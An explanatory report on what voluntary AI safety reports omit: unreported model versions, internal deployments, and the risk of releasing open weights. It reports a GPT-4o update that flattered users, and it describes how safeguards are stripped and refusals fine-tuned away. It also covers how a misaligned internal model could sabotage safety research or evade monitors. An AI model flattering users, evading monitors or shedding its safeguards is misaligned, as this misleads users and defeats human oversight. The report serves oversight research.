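# Gaps in voluntary AI safety reporting: open-weight, fine-tuned and other models that reports leave out

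## What is a voluntary safety report, and what have developers promised to report?

A voluntary safety report describes an AI model's risks, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer built. The developer publishes it without being legally required to. Since 2023, many of the largest AI companies have promised governments that they will publish such reports. The companies largely choose which models, versions and uses the reports cover, so how much the public learns depends on the scope of those promises and how companies interpret them.

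Suppose a company offers its language model on its website, where it screens requests and closes the accounts of people who misuse the service. It also lets anyone download the model. At launch, the company publishes a long safety report, but it ran every test in the report on the website version with the screening switched on. A medical software firm then trains a downloaded copy further on clinical notes and sells the result to hospitals. Even if the report is accurate, its scope is too narrow for readers to learn what a downloaded copy will do once someone has trained away its refusals, or whether the hospital version still declines the requests that the original declined.

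### The documents

The most detailed kind of voluntary safety report is usually the system card, a developer's account of the tests, risks and safeguards of a model as it is deployed, normally published on launch day. A typical system card contains results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking; an account of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave; and a description of the filters and monitoring around the model. A model card is shorter and often appears on the page where people download the model. It states the intended uses, the known limits and some test results. The two terms are used loosely, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes both together as structured documentation of a model's capabilities, limitations, training data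 and safety considerations.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which abilities or levels of risk would be intolerable without further protection, how it will check whether a model has reached them, and what it will do if one has. A periodic risk report is published at intervals instead of at launches. It assesses the risk from a developer's models at that time, which can include models the public has never used.

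These differences in timing affect what gets reported. If a developer writes system cards only for launches, it may not write one for a quiet update to an existing model or for a model it uses only internally. A framework can apply to both, but it describes the procedure and seldom gives the results for a particular model.

### The models

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training sets their values. Anyone with the file and a fairly short program to run it has the whole model.

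With a hosted model the file stays on servers that the developer or its partner controls. Users send in text and get text back. The company can put filters in between, watch for abuse, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose file the public can download, run and change. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but it cannot make downloaders keep a filter switched on and it cannot call the copies back. Such models make up a large part of the market: according to the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products.)

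People who build on a model produce derivatives, and they have several ways of doing it:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand answers written by tax lawyers. It changes the weights, and with them the model's skills or behaviour. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, in which case the new weights stay on the company's servers.
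- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It needs no new training.
- Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the file shrinks. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The rounding can alter the model's behaviour.
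- Distillation trains a second model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of the first. It requires only the answers, so a hosted model can serve as the source too.

One derivative can become the starting point for the next. The original developer may never hear of any of them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight voluntary commitments that several companies agreed to in July 2023. In one, the companies promised to publish the safety evaluations they had conducted (including those for dangerous capabilities, where disclosure was responsible), significant limits in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

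Where a commitment refers to particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excludes the listed models themselves. It is also unclear what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the promise covers many later models, but if the frontier moves with every release, companies have promised to report only on models more powerful than any already released.

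The reporting promise is narrower still, covering only "new significant model public releases within scope". The drafters did not say who decides whether a release is significant, so the company decides. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is not a public release, so the promise does not cover it.

The commitments mention weights only once, in the one on security, where companies promise to protect unreleased weights from theft and insiders. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), listed open sourcing and the principles for release decisions among the notable omissions. A company that published the weights of a model more capable than the current frontier would presumably still be committed to publishing a report, since that is a public release. But the wording does not require the company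 to test the model as a downloader could use it, with the filters removed and the weights altered. The commitments also do not mention derivative models, and a customer who fine-tunes a model has not signed them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to a second set of promises around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, which all release open-weight models, also signed. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to its official page.

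The main commitment in the Seoul text is to publish a safety framework. Each signatory promised to do this before the next summit, in France, and to include thresholds for severe risks and a procedure to follow when a model reaches them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also affirmed that they would publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, in wording similar to that of 2023.

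"Frontier AI" here means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is wider than the White House wording because it includes models that only equal the leaders. It still excludes a model that is some months behind them, even if it is the most capable model anyone can download. The definition has no benchmark, list of models or body to apply it, so the developer again decides which models count. Such discretion invites disputes. For example, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments through a novel way of releasing new models.

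Companies also have some discretion over how much they publish. They promised public transparency except where the added risk or the disclosure of sensitive commercial information would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text leaves that judgment to each company as well. Companies should still share the details they withhold with trusted parties such as their home governments.

As in 2023, the only weights the text mentions are unreleased ones, which companies must secure, and it does not mention derivatives. The Seoul wording does give a stronger basis for covering open-weight releases, because signatories should assess risk across a model's whole lifecycle and consider foreseeable use and misuse, along with how well their safeguards work. If anyone can download a model, it is highly foreseeable that someone will fine-tune away its refusals, and an assessment that ignored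 this would be hard to reconcile with the text. But this is an inference, and a company that tested only its hosted version could answer that it had broken no explicit term. There is also little outside the commitments to hold the company to, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

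### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. A Hiroshima text that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes in English calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". "Significant" is undefined here, as it is in the American phrase. A common questionnaire sets Hiroshima apart. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to submit answers for the OECD to publish.

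*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, examines the first 24 submissions under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering subjects from risk identification to the labelling of AI-made content. It set no capability threshold. The paper gives the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Participation is limited by geography, since an organisation must come from a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

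Each organisation sets the scope of its own submission. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 submissions about company-wide practice, 10 that mixed company policy with documentation of specific models, and one that was mainly about specific models. An organisation can therefore answer the questionnaire at length without saying which of its models have a safety report.

*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations preparing to answer the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, reproduces much of the original English wording. One question is whether the organisation publishes clear reports on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of its advanced systems. The follow-up is "How are new significant releases reflected in such reports?" An organisation can answer both in general terms. In the security section, model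 weights are described as trade secrets to protect. None of the original questions on transparency reporting, organisational governance or content provenance mentions open-weight releases or modified versions of a model.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new questionnaire is more structured and separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This could matter for derivative models, because a firm that adapts another company's model now fits more naturally into the scheme. Bogen and colleagues had found that deployers, including those who refine frontier models, often did not think the framework applied to them or did not know how it could help them.

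### Who answered, and what the OECD found

The OECD's public list, with entries up to 19 November 2026, has 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 published since the start of October 2026. Fifteen of the first 25 organisations appear again by name in the newer batch, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table of submissions by Bogen and colleagues shows that Google was also in the first round. Ten of the newer reports come from France, which had none in 2025. Some of the newcomers, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, are better known as users of AI than as builders of large models.

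The list has no report under the name of Meta, Mistral AI, xAI or DeepSeek. All four have released model weights to the public, but so have several companies that did report, including Google and OpenAI. Mistral AI was among the organisations that pledged in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire. DeepSeek probably does not meet the geographical condition because it is a Chinese company. Developers missing from the list may still publish information elsewhere. Being listed is weak evidence of good practice, because the OECD does not review or verify submissions.

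The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises 20 submissions from the first round. It reports that companies with consumer products publish model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, so a safety document for a business product may exist without being public. Larger technology firms reported more advanced evaluations and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of 19 submissions, makes only one remark about open-weight models, which is that training data documentation was thorough for some and thinner for others, especially among suppliers to businesses.

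Comparison between the answers is difficult, as the OECD acknowledges. Participants wanted clearer guidance and a shared glossary, but they objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, on the ground that it could penalise honesty. Bogen and colleagues were more critical. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most did not clearly separate measures already in force from those still planned. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, by which an outsider could judge them. Some developers of foundation models, the companies best able to give detail, relied heavily on links to their own system cards and policies. For those companies the questionnaire mostly leads back to documents whose coverage they had already chosen. (Coverage here means the share of a developer's models, versions and deployments that its safety reports address.)

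### Three kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing report, where the developer has published nothing on a system's safety. The developer may have made no promise to report, or may have judged that the model was below the frontier or that the release was not significant. The system may also belong to a downstream firm, like the maker of the hospital software in the example above. An outsider can find missing reports on a developer's own public models by comparing the list of models with the list of reports, but there is no complete list of derivatives.

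A missing version or use is harder to notice than a missing report, because the model does have a report. For example, a developer might test the hosted model with its filters on, while people also use the downloadable file, a quantised copy or a customised edition. To detect this gap, a reader has to find out which version the developer tested and which safeguards were active. Many reports will be informative about the deployment they describe but a poor guide to the others.

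A test can be missing even when the report covers the right version of the model. The developer may have left out a type of test that is relevant to the model's risks. For open-weight models, the obvious example is a tampering evaluation, which measures what a model can do after someone has changed its weights or internal states. Readers will notice the omission only if they know such tests exist. The developer may have had no agreed method to follow, may have decided not to pay for the test, or may have run it and not published the result. Nobody outside the company can tell which unless the developer says so.

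## Which closed models and deployments do the reports leave out?

The longest safety reports cover closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, but even these reports leave out a lot. Developers have deployed stronger paid versions, previews and quiet updates without separate reports, and they disclose little about models they use internally. They usually give a reason for an omission, but the reasons vary in quality.

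### Stronger paid versions

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Pro is meant for difficult work, costs more and takes much longer to answer. OpenAI's system card for the release covers only Thinking. Two outside researchers objected that Pro was probably the strongest system available for several risky tasks, including biological research and running cyberattacks, and that they could find no public safety evaluations of it. They had noticed the problem after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The run cost them $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, had no system card either.

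The researchers later corrected their complaint. The practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, and others had already criticised it. Pro also seems to be the Thinking model inside software that makes several attempts at a problem in parallel and picks the best one, so it was probably not a separate model.

OpenAI has given a similar reason for the omission. When it launched o3-pro, the company referred readers to the o3 card because both products use the same underlying model. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called its results for the Thinking version "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said it had not rerun most of the tests. OpenAI appears not to have directly answered the complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro.

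The argument is partly right. Anyone with ordinary access can send the same question ten times and ask a model to choose among the answers, so a basic model that is safe against determined misuse should also be safe in the paid version. But this holds only if the developer tested the basic model with a comparable amount of effort. Suppose a model solves a hard laboratory problem on 30 per cent of single attempts. If eight attempts were independent and the software always recognised a correct one, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real attempts resemble one another and real software sometimes picks wrong answers. Even so, a model that stays below a danger threshold on single attempts could cross it in the paid version.

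OpenAI accepted this for GPT-5. It ran the biological evaluations on the Pro version because the Thinking version was close to the company's "High" threshold for biological risk and parallel attempts could raise its scores. That seems a sensible rule, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI followed it for GPT-5.4 Pro. The critics thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters also apply to Pro. They were more worried that people who track dangerous capabilities would underestimate the best system on sale.

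### Reports that come after the launch

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published the first model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google said it would document the model when it became generally available. The experimental label doesn't change what the model can do for people who use it during that period, though it does mean that the company may change or withdraw the model at short notice.

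The later documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a result that would have been useful on launch day. The model had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, although it had not reached the capability level that the warning is meant to precede. This result appears in a late 2025 comparison of eight developers' model testing by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

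Google later did better with Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched as a preview in November 2025. It published a model card with the launch and a separate report under its safety framework the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still places Google's model cards slightly behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's for detail, but far ahead of most others.

### Small updates

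Developers often change a hosted model without a launch, by replacing the weights on their servers while users see the same name in the menu. OpenAI changed GPT-4o this way on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

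OpenAI published no new system card for that update. A card might not have prevented the fault, since the company was not looking for it, but a short one could have told readers that the model's behaviour had changed and which tests OpenAI had repeated. OpenAI publishes such cards for some minor releases. *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, for example, compares that version of the company's image generator with version 2.0. The newer version's images are more realistic, which could make deepfakes more convincing without safeguards.

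A developer may also decide that a model is too weak to need a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. This reasoning is fair for the most serious risks, because a weaker model adds little to what people can already do with a stronger one. But it is a poor reason to skip tests for faults like sycophancy, which can be just as bad in a weaker model.

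### Internal deployments

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as any model that a developer uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models or doing safety research. They deliberately include models that are also sold to the public. They argue that a misaligned or compromised model used for these tasks could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data.

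A report published on launch day is too late to inform anyone about this period of internal use, and the tests behind it may also come late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is the only company to have disclosed how its external evaluations relate to internal deployment. It disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use begins.

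According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and that the company set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before wide internal deployment. A day seems short for such a test, but the disclosure at least lets outsiders discuss whether it is enough. There is no standard procedure for this kind of reporting, so Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions in four categories.

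| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Benefit to outsiders | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of computing power that goes to internal models | They can follow the pace of progress and infer what safety training a model had | Rivals may learn its research strategy or speed up in response |
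| Usage | The tasks that models do; how long they run without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that experts review | They can estimate how serious an accident could be | Rivals may learn its workflows, and critics may object to high autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; scores on misalignment tests | Experts can look for weaknesses | An attacker or a misaligned model may learn how to evade the controls |
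| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to concerning behaviour | They can judge insider risk and the company's readiness | It may embarrass itself, or avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. On security, they usefully distinguish a general account of how a company trains a model to behave well, which gives an attacker little help, from the design of a particular monitor, which could show an attacker how to get past it. They are less convincing about reputation. They acknowledge that a confidential review spares a company bad publicity but cannot stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. A company that fears such a finding still has a reason not to investigate.

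For developers unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items that they think offer a large benefit at little cost:

- the concerning behaviours that the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- broad differences in capability between internal and public models
- the safety mitigations in place for internal models
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how

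Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to a section in each system card because internal models change continuously and a card tends to cover only the work that went into the released model. A card for a new chatbot, for instance, might leave out a model used to evaluate other models.

Such reports would be hard to check. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks, but they think the incentive to do so is weak, because regulators could later hold the company to its published statements. This deters only a company that expects someone to discover the truth. Giving outside evaluators access to the models would help more. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for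 a joint assessment.

### Classifiers and other narrow tools

Many of the safeguards around a large model are themselves AI models. A company may use a classifier, which sorts material into categories or scores it, to block requests or pick out images for human review. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes such tools as widely used in child safety, with little standard documentation of how they work, where they fail and what biases they have.

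OpenAI provided a rare exception on 16 November 2026, when it launched a classifier to detect images of child sexual abuse, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Child-safety teams already use digital fingerprints to find copies of known images. The classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse. OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations.

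OpenAI also published a model card, which *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of its kind. The card describes the classifier's design, intended use and categories, and gives basic details of the training and test data. It also shows the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged images that show abuse) and recall (the share of abusive images that the classifier flags). Organisations need both figures to decide how sensitive to make the classifier and when to bring in a human reviewer.

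The launch publicity was much less informative. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's claim that reviewers would check 48 per cent fewer images than with its existing system and find about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also claimed that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. These are nearly the same result, because if 52 per cent of the images contain the same number of abusive ones, each image is about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive. Neither figure shows which children the classifier tends to miss.

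According to the model card, the classifier's main detection signal flagged about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the card. Rodriguez and colleagues add that Black children would be less protected in practice if the test images resemble real cases. They cannot tell whether competing classifiers do better, because other developers publish no model cards.

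Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that other developers stay silent partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. That fear is understandable, since OpenAI has exposed a flaw that its competitors may share. But withholding the figures leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder for child-safety organisations to compensate for it.

Outside child safety, OpenAI's card is less unusual. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* covers a 2024 classifier for harmful content and describes how the company used artificial examples to reduce demographic bias. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives accuracy figures for an open-weight safety model. OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this model.

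### Missing tests in published reports

The table below covers the five closed-weight models in the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison. Each entry shows whether the institute found evaluations in that area.

| Model | Biological and chemical risk | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
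| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes, mainly biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Developers marked "yes" can have done very different amounts of work. On automated AI research, Google ran five tests from one benchmark and left out two because they required internet access, which it considered a security concern. Anthropic used a public set of software engineering tasks, two of its own research suites and an internal survey. A developer marked "not mentioned" may simply have kept its results private.

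In the July 2026 edition of its index, the institute had experts grade nine companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. One reviewer still found no data from xAI on automated AI research. Dangerous-capability testing makes up only part of the six indicators behind the grade. Others include outside review and payments to people who report faults, and each expert decided how much weight to give them. The experts worked mainly from public information, so a low grade can mean poor testing or poor disclosure.

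The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute selected. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without the model. This tests whether the model helps people cause harm more directly than a quiz does, because a model may answer every question about a laboratory procedure and still be little help to a beginner carrying it out. Trials need volunteers and time, which probably explains why developers skip them when they release models every few months. The institute also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

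There is less evidence on social impact. One of the institute's reviewers criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the absence of any discussion of how companies choose which risks to test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclose very little about how people use their main models or how those models affect the economy. AI21 Labs published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers may have done such studies without publishing them, but the companies that signed the White House commitments had promised to publish their models' effects on societal risks such as bias.

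### The limits of a transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that have followed the same companies over several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. They score each company on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company discloses a particular fact. In the 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, 34 indicators concerned the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concerned the model itself, and 36 concerned its distribution and use.

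For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the index's highest ever, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects how much effort a company put into taking part.

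The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies. Most of the companies in both editions lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new questions could account for some of these losses, and *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, includes the same caution about the changed criteria. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before, which is better evidence of a real decline.

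The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged about 50, above the average for all companies. IBM and AI21 Labs raised that figure with an average of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all companies. Publishing weights therefore does not seem to make a company more open about everything else, and the three developers whose open models have the most influence are among the less transparent.

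A high score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index is weak evidence of safety coverage, which the index was not designed to measure. The researchers score one flagship model per company. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Granite 3.3 for IBM. OpenAI could have published a full safety report on o3-pro without gaining a point. The sections on model risks and mitigations contain only ten of the 100 indicators, so a company can score well by disclosing its training data, energy use and distribution channels.

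A company that offers five models and documents one of them exhaustively could score close to 100, even though its safety reports cover only one model in five. A competitor with a short safety report on each of its five models could score poorly if it disclosed nothing about its data or computing power.

A few indicators are more relevant to the problem. They cover whether a company publishes a log of changes to a model, names the models from which it derived that model, and discloses whether customers receive a quantised version. A reader could use this information to start listing versions and look for a safety report on each. The list would still omit most internal models unless the developer chose to disclose them.

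## How can the risk of releasing a model's weights be assessed?

Before a developer releases a model's weights, it can alter the model as an attacker would, test what the altered version can do, and compare the results with those of models already available. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models in 2025, and outside researchers have published free software for parts of this process. But researchers have not agreed on how capable an attacker to assume, how to tell whether a safeguard will last, or how much added risk is too much.

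### Why testing the shipped model is not enough

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how two versions of gpt-oss scored on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released version scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. Anyone who saw only the released version's score might conclude that the model knew nothing dangerous.

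People who download a model can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that downloaders can teach the model harmful skills it lacked. OpenAI was able to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using copies of its larger gpt-oss model. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

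Testing the shipped model for a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on how well someone with the weights could score. They can always run the model unchanged, and they may be able to make a version that scores much higher. The developer wants to know the highest score among all the versions a particular attacker could make.

Testing an altered version can raise the lower bound, but it can't prove that no worse version exists. The AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His remark appears in Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project on how developers describe the attackers they worry about.

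### Testing with and without safeguards

The simplest improvement is to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report both results for every model, open or closed. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be if they failed, and testing with them shows whether they work.

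Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four hosted models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions harmless enough that models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 per cent of the harmless questions correctly, compared with 55 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with fewer than 15 per cent.

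OpenAI's o1 looks much safer than GPT-4o when both are hosted. If OpenAI published the weights of both, most of that difference would probably disappear, because the two models contain about the same amount of knowledge and downloaders could remove the refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 refuse at similar rates, but o1 contains far more knowledge, so releasing its weights would be riskier.

The test with safeguards still matters for an open-weight model, since many people will run it as it comes. Comparing it with the test without safeguards also shows how much of the model's apparent safety depends on refusals. A developer may worry that publishing the result without safeguards would help attackers choose the most useful model to download. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the developer at least disclose whether the model exceeds a danger threshold that the developer set in advance. That reveals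 less to attackers, but readers have to trust that the threshold is sensible.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, have turned this comparison into free software. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe a program that strips a model of its safeguards and runs the same tests before and after. It estimates what they call effective dangerous capability, which is a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests:

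effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but correct answers indicate hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as released.

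A more direct test would be to give the model dangerous requests and have experts grade its answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one with its reference answers would be dangerous.

The table applies the measure to two invented models. Both refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests as shipped and 10 per cent after someone removes the safeguards, but the larger model contains more knowledge.

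| Model | Accuracy | Shipped: compliance | Shipped: capability | Stripped: compliance | Stripped: capability | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Large | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The two models look almost equally safe as shipped, with scores only 0.015 apart, but their scores are 0.27 apart without safeguards. If a model's accuracy stays the same when safeguards are removed, the gap between its two scores equals its accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. A model that knows more therefore has a wider gap, even when its refusals are just as good.

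Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in five sizes of Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size from about 55 to 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The shipped models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95 per cent. Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for all the shipped Llama models except the 70-billion version, which refused less often. It rose with size for the stripped models, so the gap between shipped and stripped models widened. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

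A developer that tested only the models as released would have seen roughly the same low score for a model small enough to run on a phone and for one that needs a rack of specialised hardware. Removing the safeguards also didn't necessarily make a model worse at other tasks. With one of the two removal techniques, answers to harmless trivia questions stayed about as good as before, though with the other they were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse.

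The measure is crude, because multiplying the two rates gives the share of dangerous requests that a model answers correctly only if it does as well on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that it may do worse, in which case the measure is too high. Guessing also inflates the score, since a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and this makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. In the invented example, the large model's gap is 1.6 times the small model's, but it would be 2.2 times after a standard correction for guessing.

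The evidence also comes from only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to withstand tampering. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the software, adds that the software's small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do. The results are good evidence that refusals hide a model's knowledge, but they don't measure how much the strongest models could help a real attacker.

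### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The toolkit removes a model's restraint but does not try to teach it anything dangerous. OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. It studied a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from shortly before the end of training.

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. They trained the biology version with web search and specialist material, including extra training in its weakest area. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

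OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from the High level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

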